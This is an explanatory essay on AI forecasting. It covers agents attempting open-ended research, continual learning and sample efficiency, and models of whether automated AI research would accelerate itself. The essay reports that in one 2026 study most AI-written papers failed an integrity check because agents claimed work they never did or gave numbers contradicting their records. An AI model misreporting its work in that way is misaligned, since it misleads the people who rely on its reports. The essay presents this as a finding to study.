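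The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, and never fundamentally changed course after that. They left more than half of their model budget unspent. The original authors gave the papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

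Missing feedback doesn't fully explain this failure. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the problems the human experts later found. In dozens of rounds, no AI reviewer recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, when they needed to design better experiments.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, had doubted before it began that AI was close to automating research. Some experts told Nature that a stricter set-up would fix part of the problem. But when Kirgis and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding agent on one of the questions, it failed in nearly all the same ways. The result is convincing for the models of mid-2026, but developers have since released better ones.

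*Into the Unknown* (Welleck 2026) reports a larger test in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an idea for a follow-up paper and the conditions an acceptable paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. That standard hides partial progress, but 114 papers also failed an integrity check, usually because they claimed work the agent never did or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Anyone with the records can catch such errors, so developers should be able to train models to avoid many of them. Developers could also train models on lists of conditions like the scientists', which make open-ended work partly checkable.

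AI can also struggle when success is easy to measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique for training models and compared the gain with that from a recent human technique the agents hadn't seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. One possible reason is that testing a training technique requires training a model, which takes far more time and computing power than checking a step in a proof.

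AI has also become better at some parts of open-ended work. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared the newest models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. Designing a study takes judgement too, so tasks that can't be checked automatically differ in how hard they are for AI.

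There is good evidence of a large gap between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended work, but much less evidence that the gap is growing. Performance on verifiable tasks has clearly risen fast. To show that performance on open-ended work is falling further behind, researchers would have to give successive models the same kind of open-ended test, and Kapoor and colleagues have published only their first round.

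### What would show the chasm closing

Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with better models. If the original authors accepted, say, half of the AI-written papers on twenty new questions from several fields, it would be hard to argue that AI can't do open-ended research.

Forecasters would still need to know how the improvement came about. If agents became good at political science only after a developer paid political scientists to grade thousands of attempts, the last-mile argument would be right about what AI needs, though perhaps wrong about how long it takes to get it. It would be strong evidence against the argument if agents became good at political science after training only on code, mathematics and games. Narayanan told Cotra that this sort of generalisation, or a truly convincing simulation, would count heavily against a speed limit on AI progress. An AI company could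 settle much of this by publishing what it trained a model on and how well the model did in fields left out of the training.

Everyday errands would make a cheaper test. Narayanan said it would be "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Neither side in the Asterisk essay would have been very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. Researchers could have an agent book a few thousand refundable flights on ordinary websites and count how often it gets the destination wrong.

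## Learning on the job, memory and sample efficiency

How much practice an AI needs in each occupation depends on how fast it learns. A new account manager might learn a client's habits from a dozen mistakes. An AI that could do the same could learn each job after starting it, without thousands of graded attempts in advance. This would require continual learning, the ability to acquire lasting skills and knowledge during use, after its original training. It would also require sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level of skill from little data or practice, because one workplace produces very little data by the standards of AI training.

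### Where a model can keep what it learns

A language model's knowledge is in its parameters, or weights, which the developer normally freezes after training. A model that spends all Monday on a client's accounts therefore starts Tuesday with the same weights it had on Monday morning.

A model can still learn within a session. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once, and in 2020 GPT-3 showed that a model could pick up a new task from a few examples placed there. Researchers call this in-context learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the conversation between Kokotajlo and Erdil, gives an example in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. They improved after he showed it his own versions, but the model lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

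Long contexts take a lot of memory because the model stores intermediate results for every token. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a figure of 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Someone who takes in 2,000 words an hour takes in two million in 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. Counting each word as one token, Llama would need 640 gigabytes to store them, more than four times the size of the model itself. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so six months of watching a screen would take 320 terabytes. Newer designs need much less memory per token, but the total still grows with each day of work.

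Notes take fewer resources. An agent can save them to a file, and the software around the model (its "harness") later puts the relevant ones back into the context. But notes hold only what somebody thought to write down. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change.

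Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further and changing its weights. The code editor Cursor continually fine-tunes the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using more than 400 million requests a day. This trains one shared model in one skill, and it uses far more requests than a single employee could supply.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Changing the weights can also erase old skills. Researchers showed in 1989 that training a neural network on a second task could overwrite what it had learned from the first. This problem is called catastrophic forgetting or catastrophic interference, and *What are the real problems of continual learning?* traces today's difficulties back to it.

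A model with two weights, a and b, can show how learning a new task disrupts an old one. Suppose both weights equal 1. In task A the model adds them, and the right answer is 2. In task B it uses only a, and the right answer is 3. Training on B raises a to 3, so the model now answers 4 in task A. Setting a to 3 and b to −1 would solve both tasks, but training on B leaves b unchanged because b doesn't affect the answer in that task.

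Mixing old examples of task A into the new training would fix this, and developers do the same with large models. They can also penalise changes to weights that matter for old skills, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The first method requires developers to keep the old data and train on it again, and the other two limit how much the model can change.

Networks can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues trained networks on long sequences of image and reinforcement-learning problems, and ordinary training methods gradually stopped working. The networks kept learning only when the algorithm kept adding randomness, for instance by resetting a small fraction of little-used units, which the researchers call continual backpropagation. The result is promising, but these networks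 were far smaller than a modern language model.

### Patel, Karpathy and Sutton

Patel argued in the 2025 essay that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. He compared teaching a language model to a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt. The teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from those notes. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became, but Patel thought users had no other way to teach the models.

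He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get models to clean up transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast, and rated their work five out of ten. He expected that fewer than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped then. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel added an argument based on how AI companies spend their money. They were paying experts to help train models in skills such as using Excel. He argued that this spending would be pointless if models could soon learn these skills on the job, and that if they couldn't, AGI wasn't close. But teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but replied that most jobs also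 depend on skills particular to one company, such as recognising a certain kind of cell on slides prepared by one laboratory's method.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's self-driving work, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he said agents lacked continual learning, among other abilities, and expected the missing pieces to take about ten years. He considered the problems tractable but difficult. The episode came out before nearly all the results in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 described above, so it is a poor guide to what he would say in December 2026.

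In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, argues that the AI industry has largely lost its way and needs agents in which every component learns continually. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build them. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, think the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations of it. They therefore consider training on simulated data a mistake. But Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". His position is a reason to doubt that today's methods lead to AGI, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI late, because a company like his could succeed.

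Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year he would have said it was most of a decade away. His forecast changed even though he still isn't convinced that models can learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he complains that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

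Patel has changed his mind about automated research. In December 2025 he found it "super implausible" that an AI researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. He now thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI has become good at, where persistence and a wide knowledge of other people's ideas help a lot. Learning on the job is therefore no longer much of a crux for him, although his opinion of current models' learning is about as low as before.

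### How much less data people need

Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives the usual comparison between the amount of language people and models learn from. At 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, about 50,000 to a million times as much.

The size of this gap depends heavily on what one counts. Patel estimates that including the other senses brings a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Measured as raw information, a person's input can even exceed a model's training data. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, that a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, this comes to around 300 terabytes by age twelve. The largest training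 sets disclosed for open models contain about 40 trillion tokens, which compress to roughly 20 terabytes.

| What is counted | Person | AI model | Model's data divided by person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language only, to adulthood | 200 million tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 50,000–500,000 |
| Language and other senses, to adulthood | 10–100 billion tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 100–10,000 |
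| Information from the eyes by age 12, against text | 300 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 0.07 |

The last row probably suggests that a child needs far more data than it does, because most of what reaches the eye is redundant, as when a child looks at the same wall for an hour. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that blind and deaf people often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems. This is a problem for any explanation based on the senses. The paper also considers whether children learn quickly because they can choose what to explore, but finds their actual choices unimpressive.

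Another objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a newborn doesn't start from nothing. Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain a trained brain. Its three billion letters carry two bits each, or 750 megabytes in total, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied a very good learning procedure and drives that direct attention to what matters. Those would fit in a genome, and AI developers would have to find their own versions.

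The brain is also larger than any current model, if a synapse counts as one parameter. Patel puts it at 100 trillion synapses, against perhaps five trillion parameters. Larger models do learn more from each token, and the scaling law that DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model in 2022 gives an idea of how much:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and both exponents are around 0.3. When a developer divides a fixed compute budget optimally between N and D, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large model would make the A term vanish, so the B term could double without raising the loss. Doubling the B term means dividing D by 2^(1/0.3), or about 10. Increasing model size alone could therefore reduce the data needed by a factor of about ten, but the gap between models and people in language data is at least a factor of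 50,000. This is a good argument that enlarging today's models won't be enough to match people's sample efficiency. However, it doesn't cover changes to the training method, and it extrapolates far beyond the ordinary models the formula was fitted to.

Comparisons of how fast people and AI learn a skill often ignore what the learner already knows. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but only after 16 years of watching objects move. Dubey and colleagues tested the value of such knowledge in 2018 by disguising the ladders, spikes and other familiar objects in a simple video game. People took less than two minutes to finish the original game and more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised version.

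A pretrained model also brings knowledge to a new task, and can often use an unfamiliar notation after one example. Patel objects that even after pretraining, models need far more practice than people. Developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, and in reinforcement learning a model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student would attempt it once or twice. Both observations are right, because models learn quickly from what is in their context and slowly when training changes their weights. In Llama's case, the context holds about 35 million times as much information per token as the weights retain from training, which helps explain why in-context learning works so well and why it uses so much memory.

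The gap isn't clear evidence for either an early or a late date. Someone who knows of no way to close it may expect a long wait. But the brain is proof that a better method exists, and whoever found one would already have plenty of computing power. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, replying to Patel in 2025, estimated that the brain performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime and expected training runs of 10^27 soon. That is over 3,000 lifetimes, so an AI that learned as much as a person does from the same data and computation would quickly become vastly superhuman.

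### Whether AI needs to learn like a person

Forecasters who expect AGI soon sometimes reply that slow learning during training doesn't matter much, because a company pays for training once and then runs the model in billions of sessions. This works for skills that many customers want and that AI can practise easily, but not so well for winning elections or building a company, because nobody can rerun a campaign a thousand times to see which decision mattered.

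*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can substitute for changing a model's weights for most practical purposes. A new employee may need six months to become useful, but a model that could hold those six months in its context wouldn't need to learn anything permanently. Patel doubts this, partly because of the memory this would take. He also thinks people understand things better because they forget most of the details, and that compressing experience into weights would help a model in the same way.

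So far, frozen weights have held AI back less than Patel's essay suggested they would. The models that brought METR's time horizon up to a work week don't update their weights as they work. Greenblatt said in 2025 that most useful tasks were limited by something other than learning on the job, such as models getting confused, and he seems to have been right about programming. But METR's tasks are self-contained, so large gains on them don't show that a model would be better in its sixth month at a company than in its first.

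Copies of an AI model can also pool what they learn, an advantage that no employee has and that Patel has stressed since 2025. Thousands of copies could work in different jobs and send their experience back to one central model, which would in effect learn all those jobs at once. With enough copies, even a poor learner could collect a lot of experience quickly. Pooling should help most with what workplaces have in common, like handling an angry customer. It would do little for knowledge that matters at only one firm, and that firm may not want its competitors' AI to have it.

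Kokotajlo expects automated research to remove slow learning, among other limitations. When Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032, Kokotajlo answered with the end of 2028 and called this their only serious disagreement. He thought early versions of such learning could be crude. In *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune their model every week, and eventually every day, on new data from real work.

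### Methods for putting experience into the weights

Several recent methods are designed to make lasting changes to a model from a little experience. In one that MIT EECS described in November 2025, a model writes notes on new information and is then trained on them to retain it.

Patel considers on-policy self-distillation especially promising. Suppose a model has worked with a client for a week and has the whole week in its context. A fresh copy, without that context, attempts some of the same work. At each token, the experienced copy supplies its own probabilities for every possible next token, and training moves the fresh copy's probabilities towards them. The fresh copy should then behave as if it had the week in its context.

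The method doesn't need a program to check the work, which makes it attractive for tasks without a clear right answer. It also gives feedback on every token, where ordinary reinforcement learning may give one score for a whole attempt. Because the fresh copy learns to act like the experienced one instead of memorising a transcript, its weights should change only slightly, with less risk of forgetting. But the method can't teach anything the experienced copy failed to learn in context, and the fresh copy will also learn anything the experienced one got wrong.

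In a more speculative idea that Patel calls dreaming, a model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. A game-playing system called EfficientZero does something similar. After two hours of play on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice who had played for as long, because it uses extra computation to play out dozens of imagined moves for every real one. But an Atari game is much easier to simulate than an office, and Patel doesn't claim that anyone has made this work for general jobs.

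### What the 2026 tests found

A model can score well on a test of learning simply because it was good at the task to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, deal with this by running every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on each problem. They define the gain as

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

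A system that scores 40% when starting fresh and 55% with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

The test covers six fields, including software, disease forecasting and strategy games. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels. Some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers such quirks can answer later questions with fewer searches. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

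Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history in its context and no special memory system had the largest gain, 25.4%. When the same model kept notes, the gain was 18.2%. ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system, at $62.80 for the full test. Agents often kept wrong early conclusions even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. The result favours long context over today's memory systems, but each task is fairly short, and keeping the whole history is a good strategy only while it fits in the context.

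*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is closer to ordinary work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks covering 89 occupational roles. Each task has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The agents could keep notes and reusable procedures, but their weights stayed frozen. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 levels and passed all five levels in 23.3% of the tasks. Those figures include a second try, with feedback, at each failed level. Across 17 systems, the second try raised the share of levels passed by a median of only 5.3 percentage points.

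The two headline scores, including the 23.3%, don't show whether the best system learned as it went. An agent that had a 75% chance of passing each level and learned nothing would finish about 24% of the tasks and pass 46% of the levels, which almost exactly matches the best system's results. But the later levels may be harder, in which case a steady pass rate could hide some learning. Snorkel AI, whose researchers helped build *Continual Learning Bench*, says more generally that a better base model always scores higher even if it learns nothing.

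Both tests also used models that newer ones have since surpassed. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores suggests that learning within a session has improved greatly in 2026, but it doesn't show whether the newest models are equally good at carrying lessons from one assignment to the next. Rerunning *Continual Learning Bench* on them would be an inexpensive way to start finding out.

### Results that would move each side

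A longer version of the same comparison would be more convincing. A company could employ an AI video editor for six months, then give the same new assignments to that editor and to a fresh copy. It could also compare a person who has had the job for six months with a new hire. Suppose clients accept 50% of the new hire's videos without changes and 90% of the experienced person's, a relative gain of 80%. If the AI made a similar gain from a similar number of videos, that would be strong evidence for short timelines, especially if it could also do this in jobs unlike anything in its training and kept its old skills. If the AI did this using only notes and a long context, that would also show that such learning doesn't require changing the weights.

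Long-timeline forecasters would have a good case if the gain from experience stayed near 25% through another generation or two of models while scores without experience kept rising. AI would then be improving at what developers teach it in advance but hardly improving at learning a job. That still wouldn't persuade Kokotajlo, but he should be persuaded if a company fully automated its AI research and, a year later, still couldn't get its models to learn a new job from a few weeks of doing it.

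## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Kokotajlo can concede that today's models learn poorly on the job, because he expects AI to fix the problem once it does the research. Erdil doubts this would happen as fast as Kokotajlo expects. They disagree mainly about the software-only singularity, also called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI keeps accelerating its own research on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Erdil told Patel that this might mean ten years of progress in six months. He puts the chance of such a singularity in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

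Within those three years, AI would have to take over AI research, and progress would then have to accelerate greatly. Kokotajlo must think each step more likely than not, since the product of two probabilities can't exceed 50% unless both do. Erdil's figure is compatible with a wider range of views about each step. For example, a 50% chance of automation followed by a 30% chance of great acceleration would give 15%, and so would 20% followed by 75%.

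### The feedback loop

The standard model comes from the economics of innovation. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a company gets out of a fixed amount of compute, and let L be the amount of research labour. Software then grows at the rate

g = k·L^λ·S^(−β),

where k is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, every doubling of S cuts the pace by 29% unless more researchers make up for it.

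While people do the research, L depends on hiring. After full automation it depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with S gives

g = k·S^(λ−β),

so progress accelerates only if λ is larger than β. Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

If β is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, each doubling of S raises the growth rate by a factor of 2^0.1, or 1.07, and the next doubling takes 0.93 times as long. If λ is 0.4, the next doubling takes 1.07 times as long. The table shows how this adds up over ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement. It starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the recent rate for training efficiency used by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

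| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 5.2 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.8 years |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 2.8 years |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 1.5 years |

An r slightly above 1 is not enough for the scenario Erdil describes. With λ at 0.6, a thousandfold improvement only doubles the pace. Ten years of progress in six months is 20 times today's pace and would require about a nine-trillionfold improvement (43 doublings), which may not be physically possible. The pace therefore depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio.

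Chan and colleagues averaged estimates from three areas of AI research to get the values in the last row. With those values, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. But a λ of 1.40 is odd, since it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, reaching that tenfold speed would take about 23 months.

The early progress shown in the table may also be too slow, because automation would enlarge the workforce at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a researcher's day of work. That is enough to do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while leading companies employ thousands. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial speed-up from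 automation separately from r. Even with r below 1, a company would get this initial speed-up before progress slowed.

### Estimates of r

When software improves at a steady rate, the extra researchers must be exactly offsetting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the model, λ times the growth rate of labour then equals β times the growth rate of software, so r is the growth rate of software divided by that of labour. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. The growth rates are the logarithms of these figures, so r is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

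Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, including one that Erdil and colleagues based on chess programs in 2024 and two from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
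| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only one of these ranges lies wholly above 1, and there are good reasons to doubt all of them. Companies were rapidly adding compute throughout the period, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs or that appear only at large scale, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out reinforcement learning and better tools for agents, which would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers in the field, which is a poor proxy because the count depends on how the field is defined.

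Most of the estimates also measure the cost of training a model, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of operating the model. Tadepalli uses operating efficiency where possible, but that figure comes from the prices of a small set of open models. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the historical data are too weak to settle the question and that researchers should run experiments.

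### Work that stays with people

The model above starts from full automation. Until then, the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up, gives

overall speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/s),

where f is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times faster it gets. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the formula to science. If AI does 80% of AI research ten times as fast, the whole goes 1/(0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the overall speed-up could never exceed 5.

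This rules out an explosion only if people keep doing the remaining 20%. At 95% automation the ceiling is 20, and at 99% it is 100. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. At the 131-day doubling time Tadepalli uses, three doublings would take about 13 months, shrink people's share from 20% to 1.3%, and raise the ceiling from 5 to about 76. But the estimate assumes that AI can do any research task shorter than its horizon, and that METR's tasks are similar in length to those of real research. The evidence on messy work suggests that both assumptions overstate how much AI can automate.

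Progress could become self-sustaining before AI does all of the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate how strong the feedback loop would have to be. Epoch AI's capability index rises by about 4.5 points when algorithms become twice as efficient. If each point makes AI research about 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research effort. With r at 1, that is just enough to keep progress going at the same rate without more people or chips. They estimate that each point has actually made research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared, so 4.5 points multiply research effort by only about 1.5. By this measure, the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, though it has been getting stronger.

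That conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, and the *Rosetta Stone* estimate described earlier was sixfold. At sixfold, r would be about 1.6 and the threshold would fall from 15% to around 9%, which is where AI already is. Their value for r could also be too high, because total research inputs may be growing faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported, for example, that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

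Tadepalli adds a condition that the simple model omits. If S measures only efficiency, enough copies of a mediocre AI researcher can replace a brilliant one. As a counterexample, Tadepalli argues that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. An explosion therefore requires AI both to take on new research tasks fast enough and to become more efficient fast enough at the tasks it can already do. The returns on taking on new tasks appear to be 3.45, well above the 1 required. The returns on efficiency are the 1.07 in the table.

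Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from plausible ranges, and both conditions held in 49% of them. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49% as a probability. Someone who did, and who was certain that AI would take over research in time, would still arrive at odds just below Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo has to expect something more, perhaps that automated researchers will soon have much better judgement than people. Someone with odds as low as Erdil's has to doubt that automation will come by 2029 or believe that Tadepalli's model leaves out a bottleneck, most obviously compute for experiments.

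### Whether research would run short of compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and they need chips to do it. If the number of chips stays fixed while the workforce grows 10,000-fold, each researcher gets a ten-thousandth as much compute as before. Careful thought can replace some experiments, since a good researcher picks better ones and learns more from small ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. At zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so adding researchers without adding compute achieves nothing. Between zero and 1, extra researchers help only up to a limit, which disappears when the elasticity is 1 or higher.

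The table uses the standard formula with compute fixed and equal weight on labour and compute. It shows how much research output rises.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 3,200 | No limit |

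In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that in the 0.83 case, unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Most rows show fairly similar speed-ups with ten times the labour, but with 10,000 times the labour the range widens to between no gain and 3,200-fold. Experience with modest changes in staffing is therefore a poor guide to the effects of full automation.

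Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies shifted strongly towards compute, as expected if labour and compute replace each other easily. The estimate was 2.58, which would allow an explosion if r is also high enough.

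But researchers may need to run experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those experiments get more expensive as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity became −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more experiments.

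The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts mix researchers with other staff, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

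Some historical evidence counts against the very low elasticities. Compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and a shortage of compute or researchers hasn't halted progress. Researchers also extrapolate from small experiments to large models, as they do with scaling laws, and AI might get better at this. But compute was growing throughout this period, so the record can't show what happens when only labour grows.

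A compute bottleneck wouldn't necessarily mean a late date for AGI. Suppose the elasticity is 0.83 and automation brings 10,000 times the labour, so research goes 15 times as fast. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, and ignoring further growth in the workforce, the pace would fall back to today's after about eight doublings. That 225-fold improvement would take around ten months, compared with nearly three years at today's pace. This falls far short of ten years of progress in six months, but it would still be enough for a forecaster who thinks AGI needs a hundredfold increase in effective compute.

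### Time and coordination

Some research steps have to wait for others, however many researchers there are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that adds a vast number of engineers. The factory still can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers have to find improvements, then install them, then test them. Copies of one model also tend to think alike. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have developed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr.

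In Trammell's model, progress also depends on how fast companies get better at dividing research among many workers and combining the results. If that ability keeps up with the size of the workforce, the usual condition on r still holds. If it lags somewhat, the explosion is slower, and if it lags a lot, automation raises the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees an explosion, though an r below 1 still rules one out. To see when extra agents stop helping, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same amount of time to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. This would be much cheaper than most other experiments that could inform the debate.

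*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) focuses on how long each cycle of the loop takes. In the simple model with r above 1, S becomes infinite at a definite date. Nobody expects that literally, but Ord shows that even in the model, this requires the time per generation of AI to shrink towards zero. Suppose instead that every generation takes three months, about as long as a large training run can take today, and that successive generations improve software by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Software would then improve 1,024-fold in the first year and faster still in the second, but S would never become infinite.

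Ord's result bears more on how an explosion would end than on whether AGI arrives early, because a thousandfold improvement in a year would be enough for most short-timeline forecasts. Companies can also shorten the loop by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

### Four pictures of automated research

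*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways the automation of AI research might go. The report followed a 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where participants often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently.

In the explosion scenario, AI does more and more of the research. Research goes from perhaps 20% faster than with humans alone to 10 times as fast, then 100, then 1,000, and this rapid progress soon overcomes whatever was hard to automate. In the fizzle scenario, automation grows in the same way, but each round of research produces too little progress to drive the next, so AI's abilities level off. The model predicts a fizzle when r is below 1, or when labour grows faster than compute.

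In the Amdahl picture, AI writes code and runs experiments, but people still devise new research programmes and operate data centres, so those human jobs set the overall pace. In the expanding pie picture, people keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it. CSET adapted its drawings of these last two pictures from a post by Kapoor, and they fit his and Narayanan's view that capable AI will leave people with a great deal to do.

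When AI takes over existing research tasks and researchers move on to new ones, an outsider could easily mistake this for the start of an intelligence explosion. In both cases, a company that measured automation against last year's list of research tasks would see the share done by AI approach 100%. To tell the two apart, it would have to keep adding the tasks its researchers now do. It could also check whether progress continues at the same speed when those researchers are on holiday.

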